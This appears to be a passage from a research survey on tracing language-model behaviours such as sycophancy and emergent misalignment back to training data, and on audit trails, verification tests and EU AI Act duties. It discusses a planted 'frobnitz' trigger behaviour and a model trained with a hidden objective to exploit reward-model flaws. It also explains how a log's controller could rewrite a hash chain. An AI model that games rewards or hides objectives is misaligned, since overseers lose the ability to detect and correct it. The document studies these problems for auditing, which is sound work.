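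The methods did work when the researchers knew the data were at fault. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest.

| Method of choosing examples | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
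|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Direction of change in internal state | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe trained to recognise the behaviour | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The influence function did only slightly better than chance, and reading the examples worked best. A developer may not need attribution when harmful data look harmful, as risky financial advice does. Attribution would be most useful for finding causes that don't resemble the behaviour. Those causes are harder to confirm, though, and the results for sycophancy are discouraging.

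### Removing an example or rewriting it

Influence scores might pick out the right examples even if removing them has little effect. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, using imitation data for four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They mainly targeted abstention, which means declining to answer when a question has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They ranked the training examples by their influence on abstention and took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. Then they deleted those examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers.

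Deleting or doubling the selected examples had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers as abstentions made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as direct answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

The same thing happened with refusals of harmful requests. The table shows scores for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on HarmBench, a safety benchmark where higher scores are better. The unmodified model scored 0.841.

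| Change | Examples ranked most helpful to refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.416 | 0.631 |

The ranking did not correctly predict the effect of reweighting. Deleting the examples ranked most helpful hurt safety no more than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight did not improve it. Yet rewriting those examples as compliance did far more damage than rewriting random ones. Rewriting them as refusals raised the safety score slightly, but lowered the model's score from 0.516 to 0.252 on a test of whether it answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

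This is useful to a developer who wants to change an adviser, because the influence scores identify examples where a different answer would make a large difference. But rewriting is weaker evidence for tracing than it seems, because a rewritten example is new training data. Suppose a developer rewrites an answer about headaches so that it recommends seeing a doctor, and the adviser becomes more cautious. This shows that the adviser can learn caution from that prompt, but it doesn't show that the original answer had made it too reassuring. Luo and colleagues similarly warn against treating the effect of rewriting as a test of the influence estimate. Their results also come from imitation data, where each example has one answer to rewrite, whereas in a preference comparison a developer could rewrite either answer or reverse the label.

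### When the model learns from its own answers

In standard RLHF, preference comparisons influence the adviser only through the reward model's scores. A full attribution would have to trace a comparison's influence through the reward model and then through the answers the adviser writes during training.

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, an early attempt at such tracing, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's data. On average, the models became 31% better at recognising immoral actions, but agreement with stereotypes rose by 150% and truthfulness fell by 25%. The researchers wanted to find which training examples were responsible. If a model was trained by imitation or direct preference optimisation, they could compute each example's influence on the model itself. They considered this impossible for models trained with PPO, so they instead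 estimated how much each comparison contributed to the reward model's preference between answers written before and after training.

This shows at most why the reward model might have rewarded the change, not whether the policy changed for that reason. Li and colleagues checked their scores against the overall trends and against examples that looked harmful, but they didn't remove the high-scoring examples and retrain. They also justify the approximation by describing the loss functions as convex (having a single minimum), but a large neural network's loss is not convex in its weights.

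Later work instead looks for which of the policy's own answers, called rollouts, changed its behaviour during training. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of each record within a single round of training by comparing its gradient with the gradient of a target such as the expected reward. But an answer can also affect later rounds. If the policy praises a user's reckless mortgage plan and receives a high reward, it will praise more plans in the next round, and those answers will also be rewarded.

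In October 2026, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extended the calculation across rounds. Let Δ be how much the policy's weights would differ if one answer had been missing from training. Each later update changes Δ in two ways:

new Δ = A · (current Δ) + B · (Δ at the start of the round)

The term with A is the optimisation effect, which arises because an update from a different starting point ends in a different place. The term with B is the sampling effect, which arises because a different policy would have written different answers in that round. In a simulated moon-landing task, some training samples looked harmful within one round but were beneficial over many rounds.

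The researchers checked the estimates by removing groups of samples from the training of two simulated robots and retraining. The correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.192 for one robot and 0.218 for the other. These correlations are low, but higher than the 0.055 and 0.138 from a simpler gradient method. Leaving out the sampling effect barely changed them (0.191 and 0.218), though the test covered only two consecutive rounds, which gave that effect little time to build up. A theorem in the paper bounds how large the effect can become over longer training, but it assumes that the updates shrink steadily from round to round.

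Liu and colleagues also used a version of the estimate that takes less compute to filter data while training a language model to avoid toxic text. The model learned faster and did better in the end than with standard PPO or filtering based on single rounds. This suggests the scores carry some useful information, but a filter can help on average without correctly identifying what the model learned from any one answer.

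### A test with a known cause

To check whether an attribution method finds the right training examples, a researcher needs to know beforehand which ones they are. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) made this possible by training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to reply with the nonsense word "QZXBT" whenever a prompt contained "frobnitz". The paper also introduces BehaviorTrace, an open set of tools for repeating the test with other attribution methods.

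The model first saw ten examples of the pairing in a short stage of imitation training. It then had 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO, a method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. During the first 200 steps, about half of the answers could earn an 8-point bonus for containing "QZXBT". The answers that earned the bonus were the known cause of the planted behaviour. After training, the model gave the planted reply to 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts in three runs that differed only in random seed.

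In an earlier, similar set of runs, Nautiyal had confirmed the cause by retraining without the boosted answers, which lowered the rate of the planted reply by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of other answers had no effect. Those runs applied the bonus throughout training, so they support the later experiment but don't match it exactly.

Nautiyal then ranked the answers with several standard attribution methods, which compare an answer's gradient with the gradient for producing the planted word. One control ranked answers only by the size of their gradient, without using the planted word. Each method selected as many answers as had received the bonus, and the table shows the share of those selections that had received it.

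| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the planted word | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Expected by chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The best targeted methods did more than four times as well as chance, but gradient size alone did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance and beat the targeted methods in two of the three runs.

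This happens because of how GRPO scores answers. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four answers all earn 1 point, each is average and the model learns nothing from the group. If one of them also gets the bonus, the rewards are 9, 1, 1 and 1, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 4. The adjusted scores are then 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the model learns from all four answers. Because the bonus creates differences within groups, steps with boosted answers tend to have large gradients regardless of which behaviour the bonus is for.

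These rankings also used the same gradient for every answer in a training step, so they could identify steps but not individual answers. Among the steps in which the model had learned something, no method did noticeably better than chance.

Nautiyal therefore computed a separate gradient for each answer, using the model after 100 steps. By then, 82% to 93% of the model's answers contained the planted word, so an answer without it was unusual. The probability the model gave each answer separated answers with the word from those without it at least as well as any gradient method. The next table gives AUCs after adjusting for this probability, where chance is 0.5. "Direction" means how closely an answer's gradient matches the gradient for the planted behaviour.

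| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

Taken alone, the second run suggests that direction identifies the responsible answers and size doesn't, but the first run suggests the opposite. The second run's result also depended on luck. When Nautiyal generated new answers from the second model, the figure for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. Direction did not meet Nautiyal's preset success criteria in any of the three runs.

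One signal did hold in all three. Nautiyal isolated the part of the gradient that came from the planted word and compared it with a target built from places where the word occurred in the model's real answers. The cosine similarities were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295. When the target was built by artificially placing the word at the start of a reply, they were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111. So the context of the target matters, and a whole-answer gradient probably obscures the contribution of the few words that show the behaviour.

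This is still far from tracing a habit to its source. Both sides of the successful comparison involve producing the same word, so some similarity is expected, and Nautiyal calls the result a lead rather than a validated method. A tendency to reassure people too much has no single word to isolate, unlike OpenAI's goblins. Even for the planted behaviour, a plain text search combined with the reward records would have found nearly all the boosted answers.

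The experiment used one small model and one training algorithm, so larger models or PPO might give different results. The analysis of individual answers relied on newly generated text because the training logs had kept only a digital fingerprint of each original answer. Other researchers who trace a behaviour through reinforcement learning can easily apply the same controls by checking whether gradient size alone works as well as their tracing method and whether the result holds in another run.

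### Auditing with and without the training data

Attribution methods need the training data, which outside auditors rarely have. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how well auditors did with different kinds of access. They trained a model on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit some of these flaws, and it then exploited others that appeared only in the documents. Its hidden objective was to do whatever its training indicated reward models would score highly.

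Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not find it.

The result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much the training data contributed, because the fourth team also lacked the weights. Only one team lacked this access, so its failure could also have been due to its approach. The data were also unusually informative because they included documents that described the flaws in plain language. Ordinary preference data would be harder to search, because the comparisons behind an unwanted habit may not mention it.

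## Keeping records of data, training and decisions

Auditors can search only what a developer has kept. Nautiyal, for example, had to study newly generated answers because the training logs held just a fingerprint of each original. Several groups have therefore proposed that developers record, as they work, where data came from, how they used it and who approved the result. Auditors can use these records to answer questions that an influence function can't, such as who labelled a comparison and under which instructions.

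### Decision provenance and Reward Reports

Scientists often record the data and processing steps behind a computation so that others can repeat it. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposed using similar records to hold organisations accountable for automated decisions. The records would cover the whole chain of data leading to a decision and its effects, including where each input came from, which organisation handled it and how the system was set up at the time. An investigator could trace a bad decision back to a faulty sensor, or start from the sensor and find every decision it affected.

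There are two ways to capture such records. With disclosed provenance, a program records whatever its developers told it to record, so it misses anything they didn't think of. With observed provenance, the operating system or platform automatically records every flow of data. This misses less but can produce an enormous volume of records, and it can't capture what people were thinking. For example, an observed record on a labelling platform might show that an annotator spent nine seconds on two mortgage answers and clicked the first, but only the annotator can explain why.

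Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose the Reward Report, a document that describes what a system is trained to achieve. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), an earlier policy paper, places it alongside datasheets, which describe datasets, and model cards, which describe trained models. A Reward Report has six sections: basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation, and plans for maintenance. In the implementation section, the developer explains how they built the reward and, if it combines several terms, how they decided the scaling. They also state whether they reweighted, filtered or discarded data, and whether the sources have changed.

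The last section includes a changelog of what the developer changed, when and why. Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the key difference from other documentation, which usually describes a system at one moment. The section also lists events that should trigger a new review, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold.

A Reward Report for the April 2025 GPT-4o update would have had to include the new thumbs-up signal, its weight and the reason for that weight. OpenAI hasn't published the weight. The report still might not have prevented the launch, because developers fill it in by hand, and a team without a test for sycophancy might not have listed sycophancy as a possible failure or chosen a trigger for it. A Reward Report also describes the system as a whole, so an auditor can't trace it back to particular comparisons.

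The paper's example for chatbots is BlenderBot 3, which Meta released in August 2022 and designed to improve through users' feedback. Gilbert and colleagues worked with its designers to turn the published documents into a Reward Report. This raised questions including how often Meta would retrain the model, what outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who could veto its public operation.

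### An audit trail for a language model

Victor Ojewale, Harini Suresh and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University propose a more detailed record in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. Software writes most of it as each event happens. The record links technical events to the decisions people made about them, from pretraining to everyday use.

| Stage | Technical events | Human decisions |
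|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Sources and licences of the text, filtering, training settings, released checkpoints | Permission to start a large run, exceptions for particular sources, terms of release |
| Choosing a base model | Name, version, supplier, licence | Who is responsible, intended and excluded uses |
| Adaptation and evaluation | Dataset versions, human feedback, reward models, prompts, test results | Permission to use the data, readiness for release, conditions |
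| Deployment | Live version, hidden instructions, settings, safety filters | When to go live, for which users, who can reverse it |
| Operation | Usage, periodic checks, incidents, updates | Response to each incident, approval of each update |

Ojewale and colleagues want each decision recorded as a separate entry, so that investigators don't have to search old emails for it. An approval authorises something specific, such as a dataset or a wider rollout. A risk waiver allows a departure from the usual controls, with limits on time or scope. For example, a waiver for a mortgage adviser might allow a launch without a sycophancy test, but only to 1% of users until 30 June. An attestation is a statement that something is true, such as that the developer has a licence for the data. Each entry records the person responsible, their reasons, the exact versions concerned and any supporting documents.

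The system has three layers. In the first layer, small pieces of code called emitters attach to tools that developers already use. One emitter might report each time training starts, finishes a pass through the data or saves a checkpoint, while another might report changes to the live service. Staff enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a short form. The second layer is a log that stores every entry in order and allows additions but not edits. Each entry has a time, an author, an event type and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment.

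Auditors use the third layer to check that the log is intact, retrieve all records about one model, compare two releases or export evidence. The system can log these exports, so there is a record of who looked at what. An organisation can add rules for its sector, such as requiring approval before any deployment.

The researchers built a small open-source Python library to show that the design is feasible. It attaches to a common training tool with a few lines of code. They describe the overhead as modest but report no measurements of running time, storage or staff hours. Emitters probably add little overhead during training, since they write a few entries per pass through the data. But a busy live service can generate millions of entries, and writing down the reasons for every approval takes people's time.

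Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the design with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a bank fine-tunes a supplier's model on customer-service transcripts and launches it as BankGPT, a mortgage assistant. Months later, a customer who followed its guidance learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage doesn't suit their income. With an audit trail, the bank could look up which version was live that day, which prompt templates it used, who had approved the rollout and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. It would still have to interview staff and study the conversation to learn why the assistant recommended that mortgage.

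The bank's own records might not show the cause. If the recommendation reflected preferences that the supplier had trained into the base model, the bank could trace them no further than the supplier's name and the model's version number.

The second case concerns NoteAssist, which drafts visit notes and follow-up plans for doctors. A health system finds that some patients with abnormal test results were followed up late, and that their doctors had often used NoteAssist. NoteAssist's audit trail would show when the templates changed and whether doctors had to review each draft. Investigators would also want to know how often doctors accepted drafts with few edits, to help them tell whether the problem lay in the drafts or in the doctors' review of them. They would still need to read the patients' charts.

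Both cases are invented, so they show how an investigation could go, but not that audit trails make investigations faster or more accurate. The researchers call for field experiments on whether having a trail changes how people behave.

### One comparison recorded from end to end

Ojewale and colleagues want the trail to include the human feedback process, preference datasets and reward models, but their example events cover nothing smaller than a whole dataset. The invented record below is for a single comparison, between the cautious and the confident mortgage answers.

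| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Pair 1042: the question about £20,000 in savings, with answers A and B in full |
| Models that wrote the answers | A from draft model 5, B from draft model 6, with the settings used |
| Annotator | P-318, a qualified mortgage adviser with six years' experience |
| Instructions | Version 4, which added "favour answers that protect the user's emergency savings" |
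| Label and reason | A is better: "keeps a reserve and mentions the repayment charge" |
| Dataset | Version 7, with a fingerprint of the whole file |
| Reward model | Checkpoint 3, trained on dataset 7, with its code version and random seed |
| Policy run | Run 12, which used reward checkpoint 3, with its prompts and penalty strength β |
| Approval | Head of lending products, 1 March, after reading test report 12; UK customers only |
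| Served version | Adviser 2.1, with hidden instructions version 9, live from 3 March |

Suppose customers complain in April that the adviser discourages them from overpaying their mortgages even when they have plenty of savings. An investigator would start from adviser 2.1 and follow the identifiers back to dataset 7 and the fourth version of the instructions. If the previous adviser used data collected under version 3, the investigator would have good reason to suspect the new sentence about emergency savings. Ouyang and colleagues similarly suspected that their guidelines had made InstructGPT hedge too much, but this record would give the investigator two dated versions of the instructions to compare.

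The developer can also follow the record forwards. If they learn that P-318 isn't a mortgage adviser, they could search for that pseudonym to find every comparison P-318 labelled, every dataset that includes those labels and every AI adviser trained with them. Attribution methods can't do this, since nothing in a model's weights identifies an annotator.

But none of these entries shows that the new instruction caused the complaints. The hidden instructions might have changed on the same day, or the base model might already have favoured saving. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events, not their causes. The record still makes a causal test much easier, because the developer knows which labels to collect again under version 3 and has the settings to repeat the training. It also provides a complete set of comparisons for attribution methods.

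The developer can store all 100,000 comparisons in the dataset file and log one fingerprint of that file, which would be less cumbersome than logging each comparison separately. The fingerprint would change if anyone altered a single label.

### What a chain of fingerprints can prove

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a piece of data. The Python library uses a standard function called SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. Each new fingerprint also depends on the one before:

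fingerprint of entry k = SHA-256(entry k, fingerprint of entry k − 1)

A simple example shows how this exposes changes. Each entry is represented by a number. To get the next fingerprint, we multiply the previous one by 7, add the entry's number and keep the last two digits. The starting fingerprint is 10. Suppose someone later changes the label from "A is better" (41) to "B is better" (42).

| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Recomputed after the change |
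|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 41, changed to 42 | 11 | 12 |
| Dataset version | 25 | 02 | 09 |
| Reward-model checkpoint | 63 | 77 | 26 |
| Approval | 18 | 57 | 00 |

An auditor who recomputes the first fingerprint gets 12, finds 11 in the log and knows that something has changed. Whoever made the change could replace the 11 with 12, but then the second fingerprint would be wrong, and correcting that one would make the third wrong, and so on through the log.

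Someone who controls the whole log can replace all four fingerprints with a consistent chain ending in 00. They could also delete the approval, and the three remaining fingerprints would still be correct. An auditor can detect either change only with a trustworthy copy of the original final fingerprint, 57. Ojewale and colleagues say that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but that claim is too strong when only the developer holds the chain. Their suggestions for stronger versions include digital signatures and lodging fingerprints with an outside timestamping service. Sending one fingerprint to an outsider each day would cost almost nothing and reveal nothing about the data.

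Even then, the chain can't reveal an entry that was false from the start. If the annotator clicked B and a software fault saved A, the number is 41 and the fingerprint is 11, just as if the annotator had clicked A. Nor can the chain reveal that a manager approved a release without reading the test report. Kroll required records to describe what happened and to stay intact, and a hash chain helps only with the second. To catch false entries, an auditor needs independent evidence, such as the labelling platform's own click records or a second annotator's judgement of the same pairs.

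### Recording who the annotators were

Ordinary preference datasets lack the annotator's entry more often than any other. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records it in detail for 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who gave 68,371 ratings of answers. Every rating links to a pseudonym and a profile containing the person's age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion and experience with language models. Participants also described their values and wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave. The published documentation covers consent, pay (£9 an hour), recruitment and the meaning of every variable.

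Participants rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", which the researchers stored as a score from 1 to 100. After each conversation, participants also rated how much factuality, fluency and other qualities had influenced their choice, and wrote comments averaging 29 words.

These reasons correlated only weakly with what the same people had called important in the survey beforehand, so a developer can't use a single questionnaire about general preferences instead of recording the reason for each choice. The reasons also need caution, because they and the ratings may partly express the same approval of an answer. Except for safety, people who rated an answer highly on a quality also tended to say they had chosen it for that quality, and most of these ratings were near the top of the scale.

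Such detail makes a dataset useful beyond the original study. *PRISM-X* (2026), which studies how to fine-tune models for individual users, relies on PRISM because few other datasets have the necessary information. The records also show the sample's weaknesses. PRISM includes only English speakers, and Kirk and colleagues report that it leans towards white, Western and educated people.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) documents other details about Community Alignment that affect how to interpret a label. A labelling company hired the 3,603 annotators and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. The paper includes the exact instructions, in which annotators were asked for their own opinions rather than judgements against a set of criteria. Under those instructions, the label "A is better" means "I prefer A", but under the invented version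 4 above it partly means "A follows the rule about emergency savings". The typical annotator completed 26 conversations, but some completed many more. With a pseudonym on each label, a developer can check whether a few active people dominate the data.

The same profiles can threaten annotators' privacy. PRISM's UK and US samples had about 300 people each. If the other 900 were spread evenly over the other 73 countries, each country would have about 12, and dividing those by gender and four age groups would leave one or two people in each group. A colleague who knew that someone had taken part could then find their opinions on abortion or religion. Kirk and colleagues obtained ethical approval and consent, asked people not to include names or addresses, and let them decline demographic questions. An adviser's developer doesn't have to publish its records, so it can also use pseudonyms in the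 audit trail, keep the list that links them to people somewhere safer, and let auditors see only the annotator qualifications they need.

A log that nobody can edit is a problem if an annotator has a legal right to have their data erased. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging fingerprints and redacted summaries that point to fuller records with stricter access. The developer could then delete the fuller record without breaking the chain. However, short text is easy to guess from its fingerprint, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of "A is better" and "B is better" and see which one matches. The developer should therefore add a secret random number to the text before computing the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the record.

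### Logging what happens during training

Even a complete record of the annotators doesn't cover the reinforcement learning stage, where the policy writes its own answers. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide based on the author's own training runs, recommends saving those answers in full along with every part of their rewards, because the total can hide a problem in one part. Verma trained a model to answer questions using a search tool and added up rewards for accuracy, supporting evidence, low cost and avoiding repetition. The total looked healthy throughout, but accuracy fell while the model improved on the easier parts.

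For an adviser with two reward signals, a log might contain these averages:

| Training step | Main reward model | Thumbs signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The total alone would show steady improvement, but the separate columns show that the adviser is trading quality, as the main reward model measures it, for user approval. Staff could then read the saved answers to see what users seemed to be approving of.

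Each line of the log should also identify the training run, the step and the version of the reward code. Without the version, nobody can later tell whether scores jumped because the model changed or because the developer changed the reward calculation. Verma's runs used rewards that a program could check. The advice also applies to learned rewards, but a standard reward model returns one number, so there are no components to log unless the developer combines several models or uses one that returns named sub-scores.

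Verma suggests logging everything during evaluations but only a sample during training if the volume is too high. A sample is enough to reveal a common habit, but it would leave out most of the individual answers that attribution methods need. For ordinary advice, keeping everything may be practical. A million answers of 5 kilobytes each take up 5 gigabytes, while one saved copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The saved copies are therefore likely to need more storage than the answers, and a developer might keep only some of them.

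### When several firms share the chain

One company may recruit the annotators, another may train the reward model and the policy, and a bank may offer the adviser to its customers. Singh and colleagues point out that people usually lose track of data once it passes between organisations. The firms' interests may also conflict, because a record that clears one firm could make another liable.

Developers also have commercial reasons to keep comparisons and training logs secret. As a compromise, Ojewale and colleagues propose that each firm publish signed pointers. Each pointer contains a record's location, its fingerprint and a few harmless details such as a version number. The bank could confirm that adviser 2.1 came from a particular policy run, which used a particular dataset, without seeing any comparisons. If a regulator later obtained the dataset, it could compute the fingerprint and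 confirm that the developer had handed over the file it originally pointed to.

Until someone obtains the file, though, the bank knows only that a record exists. It couldn't learn from a pointer that the annotators had followed an instruction about emergency savings. Singh and colleagues suggest that organisations could require more visibility through contracts. A bank choosing between suppliers is much better placed to ask for this than a customer.

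### Checking claims without trusting the log

An outsider may doubt that the log was accurate in the first place. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers tended to make general claims about their training data that nobody could verify, especially for fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Other researchers had already begun to propose ways to test such claims against the model itself.

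*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer provide a training transcript containing the data in order, the training code and settings, and checkpoints saved during training. A verifier then checks whether that data could have produced those checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would take too much computation, so the verifier repeats only a few suspicious stretches and uses a less demanding test on the rest.

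The cheaper test relies on a model's tendency to do unusually well on examples it has just seen:

memorisation = average loss on unseen examples − loss on this example

Suppose the loss at one checkpoint is 3.00 on both unseen examples and a batch of training data. At the next checkpoint, it is 2.98 on the unseen examples and 2.90 on the batch. Memorisation, the gap between the two losses, has risen from 0 to 0.08, which suggests that the developer trained on the batch between the two checkpoints. In experiments with GPT-2 and similar models, memorisation was on average highest at the checkpoint straight after the model saw the data.

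The verifier can also estimate how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. Skipped examples should behave like unseen ones, and by definition 10% of unseen examples fall in the bottom tenth for the rise in memorisation. If 4% of the claimed training examples fall that low, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the claimed examples (4 / 10).

A dishonest developer could also invent a history, for example by starting from weights already close to the finished model. To prevent this, the protocol fixes the random starting point and the order of the data in advance. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. But Choi and colleagues don't claim that their methods will defeat every attack, and a verifier will almost certainly miss changes to a few examples. The methods might expose a developer who left out a whole set of clinicians' comparisons, but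 not one who reversed the label on pair 1042. The experiments also used models learning to predict text, not reward models or policies that learn from their own answers.

The verifier has to see the data and the weights, which again raises the problem of trade secrets. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes that an independent data trust run similar checks on encrypted checkpoints, but acknowledges that developers may be reluctant to reveal their training transcripts.

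Membership tests need less cooperation. They estimate whether a developer used a particular example, without requiring the training log. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, describe an earlier test for preference comparisons called PREMIA:

score = (preferred answer's probability now / before) − (rejected answer's probability now / before)

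If training made the cautious mortgage answer three times as likely and the confident one a third as likely, the score is 3 − 0.33, or 2.67. A high score suggests that the comparison was in the training data. But a model trained on many similar comparisons could shift in the same way even if this one wasn't among them, so the tester needs to compare the score with the scores of pairs that the developer definitely didn't use.

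Liu and colleagues' own test, DIBA, is for reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, where there is no fixed answer to look up. It measures how much the model's success on a prompt and its behaviour changed between the start and end of training. It reached an AUC of about 0.8 with access to both sets of weights and labelled examples for calibration. It worked less well on prompts the original model could already answer, since training had little to change. Liu and colleagues note that it doesn't directly extend to subjective preferences, which have no automatic check of success.

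A clinic could use a membership test to look for signs that a developer had trained on its clinicians' comparisons without permission. A strong result across many comparisons would give the clinic grounds to challenge a log that left them out. But the test can miss data that was used in training, so a weak result wouldn't show that the log was complete.

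## What laws require and what developers disclose

A clinic that challenges a developer's incomplete log has a stronger case if the law required a complete one, but in late 2026 it usually didn't. The European Union's documentation rules for high-risk AI come closest to covering preference comparisons, but they apply to few advisers and don't take effect until December 2027. In the United States, guidance on medical and banking software mostly concerns whether professionals can check a recommendation and whether a bank can reconstruct what its system did. Apart from a few open releases, developers voluntarily disclose little about their preference data.

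### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as credit scoring or recruitment (Annex III), and systems that are part of products EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (Annex I). Giving important advice doesn't make a system high-risk. A bank's system for judging whether a customer is likely to repay a mortgage would normally count as high-risk, but a chatbot that tells the same customer whether to overpay the mortgage probably wouldn't.

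artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* says that a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor the system in use. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. These entries all concern the system in operation. If the mortgage adviser were high-risk, its log might show that version 2.1 told a customer on 3 March to keep £20,000 in reserve, but the log wouldn't have to show which comparisons had taught the adviser to say this.

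Some engineers interpret the duty more broadly. The technical guide *Record-Keeping*, from the appliedAI Institute, connects the clause on identifying risks to experiment tracking and dataset versions, which would let staff trace a system back to its training data. This is good practice, but the article refers to the traceability of a system's "functioning", so a developer could reasonably argue that operating logs are enough. Even under the broad interpretation, staff could trace a system to a dataset version but couldn't identify an annotator.

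Operating logs may not explain failures in use either. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that what logs usually record, such as inputs, outputs and model versions, misses breakdowns in how people and systems work together. In Bean and colleagues' medical study, for instance, a log would have recorded what users typed but not the symptoms they left out.

Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes, but the Act requires them to keep technical documentation for ten years. If a mortgage recommendation turns out badly after three years, the provider may have deleted the record of the conversation but still have the description of the training data.

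The high-risk duties, including logging and technical documentation, do not apply yet because an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, they will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

### Documenting the training data

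Article 10 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their training data properly, including its annotation and labelling. Article 11 requires technical documentation containing the information listed in Annex IV, which includes where the data came from, how the provider selected and labelled it, and what the system is designed to optimise for.

Whether preference comparisons count as training data may depend on the training method. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. Direct preference optimisation uses the comparisons to fit the adviser's parameters, so they clearly qualify. In standard RLHF, developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which usually isn't part of the finished product, so a provider could argue that the comparisons trained only a development tool. That would be a weak argument for leaving them undocumented,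 because nobody can properly describe what an RLHF-trained adviser optimises for without describing its reward. But it might allow the provider to keep the documentation general.

Annotator instructions fit under "labelling procedures". A thorough provider would include the sentence about emergency savings from the previous section's invented record, while another might write only that trained contractors compared answers for quality. Neither provider would have to list individual comparisons.

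Most companies that offer advisers don't train the underlying model. The Act therefore has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. These duties have applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, providers must document the training process and the type, source and amount of data, and give regulators this documentation on request. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the documentation must also describe adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. That description should cover a reward model if the developer used one. Companies that build on the model receive a shorter set of documents.

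The public gets only a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template for this summary covers all stages of training, including alignment, but developers mostly describe the data by broad type of source. A reader might learn that a developer used data from its users, but not that the data included thumbs-up ratings or how much those ratings counted.

| Duty | Preference comparisons | Annotator instructions | A supplier's reward model |
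|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk system (Article 12) | Not covered, on the narrower reading | Not covered | Not covered |
| Documentation of a high-risk system (Articles 10 and 11, Annex IV) | Described as a dataset, if they count as training data | Probably, as part of labelling procedures | Only as far as the supplier shares information |
| Documentation of a general-purpose model (Article 53, Annex XI) | Type, source and amount | Not named, but may form part of the training method | Probably, in documents that regulators can request |
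| Public summary of training content | Broad categories | Not covered | Not covered |

### Medicine: can a clinician check the basis?

US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

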